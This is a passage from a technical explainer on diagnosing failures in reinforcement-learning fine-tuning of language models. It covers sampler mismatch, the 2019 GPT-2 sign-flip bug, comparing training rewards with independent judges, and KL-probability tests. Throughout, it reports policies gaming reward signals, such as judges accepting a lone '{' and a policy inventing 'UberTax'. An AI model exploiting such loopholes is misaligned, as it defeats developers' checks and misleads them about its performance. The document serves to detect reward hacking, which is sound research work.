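| Every token gets a random weight that averages 1 | No |

The larger weights on rare tokens also caused a lasting drop in performance. The random weights had a standard deviation of 0.2, so they were often as far from 1 as the smallest harmful multiple, but their errors cancelled out on average. Mismatch can harm training through bias, which pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution, or variance, which makes it stall (Li and Liu, 2025), and bias caused the harm in this experiment.

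Once the mismatch starts growing, it reinforces itself, because the sampler more often draws the tokens to which it gives too high a probability. In the two-token example, m averages 1.04 over the sampler's own draws instead of 1. This bias is largest for rare tokens, and the growing mismatch distorts their weights further. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse. The same pattern was much milder in a 7-billion-parameter model without experts, trained on different data. Its mismatch rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108, while the mixture-of-experts model's rose from 0.014 to 0.027 over the same number of steps.

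### Does this break the two-way split?

Objective-level hacking works like reward hacking, but its training curves look like optimization collapse. The checker is sound, and the updates may well raise the quantity that the code computes, but mismatch and clipping have changed that quantity so that it no longer matches the reward the developers wrote.

The curves matter more for diagnosis. The training reward does not rise, so nobody will find a trick that the checker rewards, and rewriting the checker won't help. One drawback of calling such runs optimization collapse is that "collapse" suggests random damage, but the random weights in the table did not worsen the mismatch.

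It is less certain that the optimiser exploits the false signal. Dong and colleagues tracked an approximate measure of the signal and found that it grew in a distorted run, as their account predicts. A simpler explanation also fits. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights, and that smaller updates can suppress it. Biased token weights might therefore steadily push the model into a region where rounding errors are larger, without any reward from the covariance. Random weights would not push consistently in any direction, so they would be harmless under this explanation too.

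Dong and colleagues report falling validation scores and abnormal entropy in these experiments but include no samples of the broken models' text. Entropy collapsed in some runs, which would fit repetition loops, and surged in others, which would fit word salad. In a summary for general readers, they say that a model may lose its general language abilities in severe cases.

### Damage that the averages miss

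Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a slower failure in agents that use tools. The average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed stable while a small share of the probability ratios became extreme. The problem was concentrated in the text the agent wrote after a tool returned a result.

Tool output in the context is text that the policy did not write and may rarely have seen. The reference policy in the ratio often gives a low probability to what the agent does next. Dividing by this low probability produces a large ratio, so even a modest update can have a large effect. As training continues, these contexts make up a growing share of the data.

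Averages hide this because the noise in an update depends on the square of the ratio. If 999 of 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1 and the other has a ratio of 40, the average log-ratio is only 0.004 nats, so an estimate of the KL divergence barely changes. But the average squared ratio is 2.6 instead of 1, which makes the batch only as informative as about 415 equally weighted tokens.

Microsoft therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio, separately for text written before and after tool calls. It rose steadily after tool calls and stayed flat or fell before them. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the rise, which supports the explanation. The experiments were short and small, and the post includes no sample text. They show that the updates were becoming unstable, but not that the agent wrote gibberish.

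The KL divergence can also fail to reveal ordinary mismatch between the trainer and the sampler. In the matched-sampler study, the run that recomputed the old probabilities was already losing reward, but its KL estimates stayed close to the healthy run's for about 700 steps. Those estimates compare the trainer's probabilities before and after an update, so they don't include the sampler's.

Other measurements can give earlier warning. *RAGEN* (2025) follows agents that began with varied reasoning and ended up repeating fixed templates. In one simple game, the spread of rewards between attempts fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. In Dong and colleagues' runs, the mismatch rose noticeably before the entropy or gradient size looked unusual.

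## What did the 2019 sign-flip bug show?

In 2019, a bug in OpenAI's training code reversed the reward for a GPT-2 model. Instead of gibberish, the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues describe the incident in a single paragraph, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives almost the same account. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. A refactor, which reorganises code without meaning to change what it does, then flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers say a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards negative sentiment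 while still keeping it close to natural language. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

The labellers' instructions probably explain why the text was explicit and not merely gloomy. Under those instructions, explicit continuations would have lost almost every comparison, so the reward model learned to give them its lowest scores. The sign flip turned those into the highest scores.

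### Four sign combinations

The training reward and the KL penalty can each have the right or the wrong sign.

When the penalty has the right sign, the exponential formula for the best policy still holds. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, calls that policy a "reward-tilted reference". Flipping the reward alone tilts the reference model the other way:

π ∝ ρ · exp(−r/β)

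With the reward's sign flipped, training pushes the policy toward the text people like least, but the policy still starts from the reference model's probabilities, so fluent bad text is initially much more likely than garbled bad text.

When the penalty has the wrong sign, it becomes a bonus for moving away from the reference model, and the formula no longer applies. The optimiser then maximises

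Σ π(y) · [ ±r(y) − β log ρ(y) ] + β Σ π(y) log π(y)

where the sums run over all possible texts, and ±r is the reward with whichever sign the code gives it. The first sum is an average, so it can't exceed the value in brackets for the best single text. The second sum is never positive, and it is zero only when one text has all the probability. The best policy therefore writes one text every time, and the term −β log ρ favours a text that the reference model finds extremely improbable.

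To illustrate all four outcomes, suppose β is 0.5 and only five texts are possible. The last four columns give each text's probability under the best policy for each objective.

| Text | Probability under ρ | Reward r | r − β·KL (correct) | −r − β·KL | r + β·KL | −r + β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.5 | +1 | 88% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0 | 12% | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −4 | about 0 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
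| Happy word salad | 0.000000001 | +8 | 0.2% | about 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Random tokens | 0.000000001 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0 | 100% |

With the correct signs, happy text has a weight of 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.7, neutral text has 0.49, and word salad has only about 0.009, even though its reward is by far the highest. Flipping r gives explicit text a weight of 0.01 · e⁸ ≈ 30, far more than neutral text's 0.49, although the reference model produces neutral text 49 times as often.

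When the penalty becomes a bonus, a probability of one in a billion adds 0.5 × 20.7 ≈ 10.4 points, so word salad scores highest with a total of 18.4. If the reward is flipped as well, word salad drops to 2.4, explicit text gets 6.3, and random tokens score highest with 10.4.

In a real run, the bonus would overwhelm the reward, so gibberish would score highest whichever sign the reward had. GPT-2's continuations were 24 tokens long, and randomly chosen strings of that length have an average negative log-probability of at least about 260 nats under any language model. At β = 0.1, that is worth 26 points, while the reward model's scores for ordinary text had a standard deviation of 1.

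OpenAI's method for setting β would make things worse. In the sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats, raising β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was too high. If the penalty has the wrong sign, a higher β pushes the policy further from the original model, which raises β again. At 2% per update, β doubles every 35 updates, and a run of two million continuations has roughly 1,950 updates.

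### How one bug could flip two signs

The model's text was fluent, so the code must still have been subtracting the penalty. OpenAI's account seems to contradict the table because it says the bug flipped both the reward and the penalty, which might suggest the last column, where the model writes random tokens.

OpenAI did not publish the faulty code, so any explanation is a reconstruction. The most natural one takes "the reward" to mean the whole penalised reward. Flipping that total turns r − β·KL into −r + β·KL, which does produce incoherent text, as the researchers say it usually would. If the bug also flipped the penalty inside the total, the penalty changed sign twice:

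−(r + β·KL) = −r − β·KL

The two flips cancel for the penalty, but the reward is flipped only once, so the objective is the same as if only r had been flipped.

A single mistake can cause both flips if the two places in the code share a sign. Suppose the code used a constant s, equal to 1, both when it added the penalty and when it passed on the total:

R = s · ( r − s · β·KL ) = s·r − s²·β·KL

Changing s to −1 reverses the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged, because s² is still 1. A programmer might add a constant like s to switch between maximising a reward and minimising a loss.

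The sign of this penalty is easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reproduction of the code that OpenAI released with the paper. It explains the penalty as β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, added to the score. Taken literally, that rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. In the post's worked example, the log-ratios for three tokens add up to +0.26, so the policy would gain 0.26β when it should lose that much. The reproduction closely matches OpenAI's learning curves, so the mistake is probably only in the explanation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, instead defines the penalty as a positive number that the code later subtracts from the score. Anyone moving code between the two conventions could easily reverse the penalty, or reverse it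 twice.

### The missing half of the popular story

Popular accounts often mention only one of the flips. The description of a video on Lifeboat Foundation's *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd* (2024) blames "flipping a single minus sign" and omits the KL penalty, although the video itself covers it. One wrong character may have been the cause, as the constant s illustrates. But the output was readable because the penalty kept working, whereas a wrong sign in front of the whole objective would have produced gibberish.

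This also helps to explain why similar mistakes are often harmless. In *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum thread about whether such a flip could be disastrous in a far more powerful system, one commenter recalls making this mistake many times and says the usual result is a system that fails to learn anything. The commenter is describing systems that start with no knowledge. GPT-2 could already write before reinforcement learning began, and the reward model already captured in detail what people disliked, so the reversed reward only had to steer an existing skill.

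The same commenter says that people would turn off a system that behaved this way, as OpenAI did. According to the paper, though, the run had already finished. Another commenter says that the error becomes clear very early in training. This is probably true of the text, but nobody was reading it at the time.

### What fluent text is evidence of

Fluent text is evidence that the KL penalty has the right sign and is strong enough, but not that the reward has the right sign. In the example, the correct objective and the one with a flipped reward both produce readable text almost every time.

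Gibberish can come from a weak or missing penalty as well as from a reversed one. With β at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and every sign correct, word salad has a weight of about 79,000 and happy text only 27.

Many current training runs have no KL penalty to test. Lambert notes that GLM-5 and Kimi's recent models dropped it. If a run like that accidentally rewarded wrong answers to mathematics problems, the model might stay fluent even without the penalty, because training would nearly stop. Under GRPO, the policy would soon get every answer to most questions wrong, and those answers would all get zero weight.

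### What the measurements would have looked like

The KL divergence would probably have looked normal. If the faulty run used the usual sentiment settings, the controller would have held it near 10 nats. That is enough for a policy to write only a kind of text that the reference model produces once in 22,000 attempts, because restricting a model to texts that make up a fraction p of its usual output gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats. In the five-text example, the explicit policy is only 4.4 nats from the reference model. Lambert says that practitioners treat a very large KL divergence as a sign of a bug or a broken model, but that check would have missed this bug. The reference model's probability for the text would also have looked unremarkable, since explicit passages are ordinary prose to a model trained on many novels.

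The logged reward depends on where the code flipped the sign. TRL records the reward model's score, the penalty and the total separately. If the reward model scores the explicit text at −4 and the penalty is 1.5, the faulty total is 4 − 1.5 = +2.5.

- If the code logs the score before the flip, the score falls to −4 while the total rises to +2.5. The correct total would be −5.5, so anyone who checks the arithmetic will find the bug.
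- If the code logs the score after the flip, the log contains +4, 1.5 and +2.5. These numbers are consistent, and every curve looks like a successful run.

The paper doesn't specify which values OpenAI logged. In the second case, the curves would look like reward hacking, with reward rising as the text got worse, but the reward model would have scored the text correctly. Retraining it on more labels would not help and could make things worse, because the more reliably it detected explicit text, the more consistently the reversed objective would reward that text. Running one cheerful text and one explicit text through the full reward code and checking which gets the higher reward would expose the fault in minutes.

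The labellers were better placed to notice the problem than anyone watching the curves, but the usual question gave them no way to report it. If all four continuations came from the faulty policy and were explicit, the labellers still had to pick one, so the label recorded only which was least bad. OpenAI's setup for collecting labels during training also included mixed comparisons, with two continuations from the starting model and two from the current policy. In a healthy sentiment run, labellers eventually preferred the trained model to its starting point in 88% of comparisons. In the faulty run, that share should have dropped towards zero, but the paper doesn't report whether the run included these comparisons. Reading a few samples would also have revealed the problem, though not which line of code had caused it.

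### A cord for the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the incident by letting any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong. Toyota's *Production System* describes a cord that workers pull when they notice a problem, which lights a signboard, the andon, to call the person in charge. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes a fuller account, in which the line stops when it reaches the next fixed position. A second Lean Blog post (2026) adds that pulling the cord is a request to stop. The line may keep moving if someone fixes the problem before it reaches that position.

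An alert alone would have done nothing while the researchers slept. Under Toyota's rule, the line stops unless somebody solves the problem first, so a training run that followed it would have paused at its next checkpoint and stayed paused until morning. Labels usually came back about 30 minutes after the model produced a sample, so the first complaints could have arrived early in an overnight run.

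Labellers often disagree. On the sentiment task, two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If any labeller could stop training for good, a few confused or careless workers could halt healthy runs. A temporary pause that an engineer can quickly lift would be much less disruptive. A labeller who sees nothing but explicit text is also unlikely to be mistaken about it.

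The people who notice a problem also need the power to act on it. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but offline evaluations and tests with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI released the update anyway, and Willison thinks its biggest mistake was letting those metrics overrule the testers.

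## What does comparing the training reward with an independent judge tell?

The training reward alone can't show whether a run is improving, because reward hacking raises it just as real progress does. An independent judge's scores provide a comparison. The judge can be a person, another reward model or an LLM, as long as its scores never influence the policy's updates.

The test needs a fixed set of prompts and two checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. Each checkpoint answers every prompt. The developers score the answers with both the training reward and the judge, and note whether each score rose or fell from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

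| Training reward | Judge's score | Usual reading | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | A sign error in the logged reward, or a judge that grades something the reward was never meant to measure |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse | A hack that began and then broke down between the two checkpoints |
| Steady | Falls | Reward-neutral drift | A fault in the sampling or serving code |
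| Rises | Rises | Real improvement | A flaw that the reward and the judge share |
| Falls | Rises | The reward penalises something good | A flaw in the judge |

The judge has to grade what the reward was meant to measure. In a run like Magistral's, the checker's reward could rise while a readability judge gives lower scores because the text mixes languages. That matches the first row, but the mixing may not have increased the reward. A judge that grades correctness would avoid this false alarm, and a separate readability score could track the language mixing.

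The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. In the *Stop Summation* run, the policy learned to repeat itself within five gradient steps, so two checkpoints 100 steps apart would show only that it had collapsed.

### Experiments with a known right answer

Using people as judges for this test would take a lot of their time, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. Because the gold model defined the true standard in this setup, any gap between the two scores was the proxy's error.

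The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to each proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats. It is back at its starting level at about 400 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation.

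Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and studied how much divergence a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true gain grows with the square root of the divergence until the divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That limit is about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons and only about 21 for a billion. The summarisation policy that wrote "postponees" had diverged by about 250 nats. The limit is rough because the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to that of any other, while real reward models generalise.

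In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This method needs no extra labels, but it reveals only errors that depend on which half of the data a model saw. If the labellers all liked confident answers, both models would overrate them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' errors may be correlated.

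More recent versions of this comparison use LLM judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the policy on a separate benchmark. The researchers did not train against Sonnet because it cost 20 times as much. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%.

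### 1,920 small comparisons

These experiments track averages over many prompts. Abahana instead applied the test to one prompt at a time, in policies about the size of GPT-2. Two LLM judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, each rated every answer's helpfulness once, from 1 to 10. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints on 64 prompts gave 1,920 transitions across all the training settings. Abahana labelled each transition by the direction in which the reward and Claude's score moved.

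Some transitions look like clear reward hacking. In one, a policy asked about tax software first named H&R Block and TurboTax, but 200 steps later it described "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while Claude's score fell from 6 to 2 and GPT-4o-mini's from 7 to 4.

The setting with the most hacking labels was "aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty. It produced 256 transitions. In 120 of them both scores moved:

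| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Training reward fell | 30 | 27 |

Only one of the scores moved in another 126 transitions, and neither moved in the remaining 10. Abahana classifies the 37 transitions in the top right (14.5% of the total) as reward hacking and the 27 below them as optimization collapse.

Abahana's main conclusion is that averages can hide reward hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, the average scores never showed reward hacking between checkpoints, but the scores on some individual prompts did.

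### Could chance produce these labels?

If the reward and the judge's score had each gone up or down at random, about 30 transitions would have landed in each cell of the table, and the actual counts are close to that. A chi-squared test of whether the two scores are related gives 1.55. Unrelated scores would produce a value at least that large about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2), though this p-value is approximate because the same 64 prompts recur in all four pairs of checkpoints. The counts give little evidence that the judge's score tended to fall when the reward rose. They don't rule out hacking, however, and the tax answer is hard to explain as noise.

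Abahana's labels are sensitive to noise because they count any score change larger than 0.00000001. A reward model's score has many decimal places, so almost any change in the text changes it. Across all settings, 127 transitions got the reward-hacking label, and raising the threshold to 0.2 cut that to 86. But the judges mostly gave whole numbers, so a threshold of 0.2 still counts a one-point change in a judge's score, even if it is only noise.

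The data also seem to include an accidental measurement of how much the judge's score varies on identical text. In the settings without reinforcement learning, Abahana appears to have scored the same finished models several times. Neither the reward nor the judge's score changed in 418 of 512 transitions, and exactly one of them changed in the other 94. If the text had changed in those 94 cases, the reward would have changed and the judge's score would often have changed with it, but the two never changed together. The most likely explanation is that the judge gave identical text a different score about 18% of the time.

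Noise could also explain part of Abahana's early-warning result. A simple statistical model predicted which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest predictor was a high earlier score from the judge, and a low training reward also raised the predicted risk. Chance alone would produce the same pattern, because an answer that gets a high judge's score and a low reward by luck will probably be followed by one with a lower judge's score and a higher reward.

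The number of labeled transitions affects how to read the averages. In one of the three settings with hidden reward hacking, only one of 128 transitions had the label. Averaging is supposed to remove isolated events like that if they are noise. The other two settings had 12 of 128 and 19 of 256, so they are better candidates for real local failures.

### Setting a noise margin

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to score the same answers 50 times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variance in the scores was noise, and a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. A change between two checkpoints involves two scores, so its margin is √2 times larger, or about ±1.7. A drop from 7 to 6 on one prompt could therefore be noise. Averaging ten scores per answer would shrink the margin on the change to about ±0.5. The answers in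 the study scored above 9 on average, so the noise on weaker text may differ.

Repeating the scoring makes a judge's estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias, according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay grading.

It also doesn't remove the randomness in sampling answers. A policy can write a good answer and then a bad one to the same prompt with no training in between. Developers can measure both kinds of noise together by sampling two sets of answers from one checkpoint and running the whole test on them. Any reward-hacking labels that appear are false, and comparing two different checkpoints should produce clearly more labels than this.

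Averaging over prompts also reduces noise in the judge's scores. If the score for one prompt typically changes by 2 points in either direction, the average change over 64 prompts has a standard error of 0.25, so a fall of more than about half a point is unlikely to be chance. Word salad should lower the average by much more than that if the judge is competent, so the noise matters most when text is just starting to degrade.

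### Failures that training created

A judge may find many bad answers at the second checkpoint, but the starting model may have written bad answers too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bad answers that appeared during training from those the starting model already gave. They studied models that answer questions about images, which were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. One reward gave 3 points for refusing a dangerous question and took away 3 for answering it, but put only 1.5 points at stake on a harmless one. On ambiguous questions, it gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

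After the smallest model was trained with this reward, a larger model acting as judge classified 42.6% of its answers as hacking. The researchers then looked only at prompts where the trained model's answer earned more reward than the starting model's. In several settings, including this one, hacking was more common on these prompts than overall. The researchers conclude that training was actively creating failures.

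This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison checks whether the reward rose but not whether the starting model's answer was already bad. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word. If the starting model refused a harmless question in 60 words and the trained model refused it in 10, the reward rose by 0.5, and the comparison would count an old failure as a newly rewarded one. A stricter count would include only prompts where the judge accepted the starting model's answer and rejected the trained model's.

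In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) take the individual rubric criteria that the training judge newly marks as satisfied at each checkpoint, and measure the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejects. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The initial 39% may largely reflect the judge's ordinary errors, so the rise is better evidence that training was exploiting them. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

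The size of the changes is also informative. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares reward models for agents that operate a computer, using rule-based checks of the finished task as the independent standard. With one reward model, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the reward model but by only 5.1 according to the rules, which leaves 25 points unconfirmed. Both scores went up, so this would count as an improvement under the direction table. Another reward model gave lower pass rates than the rules throughout, by 16.9 points at the start and 13.9 at the end. The change in the gap between two scorers is therefore what matters, since the gap at one checkpoint is not very informative.

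### When the judge misleads

A judge that misses the same flaws as the reward will approve of a hack. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a strong judge, and other strong judges using the same rubric also rated it as improved. Judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric mostly rewarded the presence of content. An independent judge therefore needs different instructions as well as a different underlying model.

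A bias that the judge applies equally to every answer cancels out when the checkpoints are compared, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises, as Yang and colleagues note. They concede that a judge whose errors change with the policy could produce this pattern. If the judge dislikes long answers and the policy starts writing longer ones, the judge's scores will fall even if the answers are just as good. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked which criteria the training judge was overcrediting, and found that the policy was relying on template-like shortcuts.

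Several of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested would rate a policy that only ever wrote "Thought Process:" as an improvement. Reference labels can also favor nonsense. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a benchmark item whose label gave the correct answer, "no", a score of 2 and a jumble of unrelated questions a 4.

The code that reads the judge's verdicts can also have bugs. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a script searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, so it also counted INCORRECT verdicts as correct. For a small model answering trivia questions, it reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The researchers caught the bug because they had already read some wrong answers. A judge that never gives a bad mark needs checking before use.

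### When the reward's scale moves

The training reward can also mislead, because many training programs rescale it before logging it. GRPO's normalised rewards, for example, always average zero. Other recipes divide by a running standard deviation. If the average reward falls from 2.0 to 1.8 while the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the normalised reward rises from 2 to 3, and a collapse looks like a hack. Logging the penalised reward can make a hack look like a collapse, since a growing KL penalty can outweigh a real rise in r.

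Sometimes the reward changes. With Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues randomly removed 30–50% of the criteria at each step so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. An unchanged policy could therefore get different rewards at different steps, so they always evaluated with the full rubric. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward model roughly every week in part of their work. To make scores from different reward models comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

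The safest approach is to rescore the answers from both checkpoints with a frozen copy of the reward function, before any normalisation or penalty. This also guards against a sign error like OpenAI's in 2019, as long as the frozen copy bypasses the faulty code.

### Testing the judge with planted gibberish

Developers can test a judge before trusting it by giving it worthless answers and measuring how often it accepts them as correct. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges this way on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of worthless answer, including random strings, a lone "{" and "Thought process:". One small specialised judge, xVerify, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems.

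High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's normal answers but accepted "{" as an answer to 63% of the problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 0.933, but accepted "{" for only 13%. When Lyu and colleagues trained policies on hard problems against each judge, the policies found a loophole in the more accurate judge in all three runs and in the other judge in one of three.

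They also found that which loophole a policy exploits first depends on how often the judge accepts a string and how often the policy writes it. The product of the two rates correctly predicted the first loophole in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the acceptance rate alone did so in 6.

The most useful planted answers for testing an independent judge are those the training judge already accepts, since the policy is likely to converge on them. Developers can add repetition loops, shuffled words and, if the run has already gone wrong, some of the run's own output. The sample needs to be fairly large, because a judge that rejects all of 30 planted answers could still have a true acceptance rate as high as 10% for such answers, while rejecting all of 471 puts that rate below about 0.6%.

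The judge must also keep accepting good answers, or it could pass the test by rejecting everything. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites a good response so that it clearly breaks the rules but keeps its topic and structure, then checks that the verdict flips. In a separate check, it changes only the spacing and layout, which should not affect the verdict. The first check is worth running even on capable judges, because Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often fail to update their decision when either the response or the criterion is reversed.

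A separate filter can sometimes catch gibberish that a judge scores wrongly. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) uses an LLM to remove repetitive, incoherent or otherwise broken responses before another judge scores the rest. When comparing checkpoints, developers should give the removed responses the lowest score instead of dropping them. Otherwise, a policy that writes gibberish half the time would be judged only on its fluent responses.

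## What does the original model's probability for the text tell?

The reference model's probability for a text measures how far training had to move the policy to produce it, while a judge's score shows whether the text got worse. In a run with a KL penalty, the penalty grows with that distance, so developers can check whether the reward was high enough to outweigh it.

### Computing the probability

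Developers compute log ρ(y|x) by feeding the reference model the prompt followed by the suspect text, then adding up the log probability of each token in the text, given everything before it. This takes a single pass through the model, with no sampling.

The original model has to score the text with the same settings as in the run's KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues lowered GPT-2's temperature to 0.7 by dividing its logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, by 0.7, and used this sharper model as ρ. This moved a token from 7 nats behind the most likely one to 10 nats behind, so scoring a text at the wrong temperature can give a very wrong value for its distance from the original model. Scoring the recorded tokens is also safer than scoring the printed text, because retokenizing gibberish can produce different tokens.

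The text's log-probability means little without a comparison. Developers can sample a few hundred continuations of the same prompt from the reference model and score them the same way. Suppose ordinary 24-token continuations of a story average −2 nats per token, or −48 in total, while the suspect text totals −108. The 60-nat gap makes the suspect text about 10^26 times less likely than a typical continuation.

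Total log-probabilities are misleading when texts differ in length. At 2 nats per token, 500 tokens of fluent prose total −1,000, far below the −260 or so of 24 random tokens. Developers therefore use the average per token to judge whether a text looks strange, often reporting it as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Perplexity is 7.4 for the ordinary continuations above and 90 for the suspect text.

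A low probability shows only that a text is far from what the reference model normally writes. GPT-2 produced improbable word salad because it earned reward, while the policy in Hao and colleagues' run produced improbable stray tool-call tags because the updates had damaged it. An excellent proof is also improbable if the reference model could almost never have written it.

### Does the reward cover the distance?

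The formula for the best policy gives a sharper test. Take a degenerate text y and a normal answer y₀ to the same prompt. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other cancels Z(x), which leaves

π(y) / π(y₀) = [ ρ(y) / ρ(y₀) ] · exp( (r(y) − r(y₀)) / β )

The reward difference divided by β has to make up for the gap in log ρ. Suppose the suspect text above, which is 60 nats less likely than the normal one, scores 8 points higher.

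| β | Nats the reward pays for (8/β) | Nats needed | Predicted odds of the degenerate text against the normal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 267 | 60 | e^207 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 60 | e^20, or about 500 million, to 1 |
| 0.133 | 60 | 60 | Even |
| 0.5 | 16 | 60 | 1 to e^44, or about 10^19 |

At β = 0.1 the text's extra reward outweighs the penalty, and reward hacking is a good explanation. At β = 0.5 it doesn't, so gibberish in that run needs another explanation, such as damaging updates or a bug. The break-even β is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, here 8/60. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, so one extra point of reward offset 33 nats, compared with 10 for their news summaries.

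The test needs only two texts, so it works where direct estimates fail. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy by drawing many continuations from ρ and weighting each by exp(r/β). This works only if the samples include the texts that the best policy prefers. At larger KL divergences, the method needed more samples than they could draw. Drawing a text with a log-probability of −60 nats under ρ would take something like 10^26 samples.

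### One string or a whole kind of text

The odds compare only two strings. A degenerate text can be more probable than any single normal answer and still be rare overall, because there are a great many normal answers.

In the example, the suspect string's log-probability under ρ is −108, so a policy that writes it every time has a KL divergence of 108 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 10.8 points, more than the 8 points gained. The gain is therefore large enough to favor the string over one normal answer, but too small to favor a policy that writes nothing else.

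The reward gain could outweigh the penalty if the policy wrote many different garbled strings. If M strings are equally probable under ρ and all score 8 points higher, spreading the policy evenly over them cuts the divergence to 108 − log M. At β = 0.1, the penalty falls to 8 points when log M is 28, which takes a little over three interchangeable words at each of the 24 positions. That many is easy to imagine for word salad. At β = 0.5, the policy would need about 46 interchangeable words at every position, all equally well rewarded, so the conclusion that the text is not reward hacking is much safer there.

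Developers can avoid the problem by comparing the whole policy's average penalised reward at a later checkpoint with its value at the first step, when the penalty is zero. If the average has fallen, the policy scores worse on the objective it was trained to maximise, so the reward as written can't explain the gibberish. For the policy that always writes the suspect string at β = 0.1, the average is 2.8 points below its starting value.

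### When the test settles little

Policies rarely reach the formula's optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, although the formula allows only one best policy for each β. A favourable result therefore shows only that the reward could have outweighed the KL penalty for the text, not that training produced the text for that reason. For reward hacking, the training reward must also have risen. An unfavourable result is stronger evidence, because a working optimiser should not move towards text that lowers the penalised reward.

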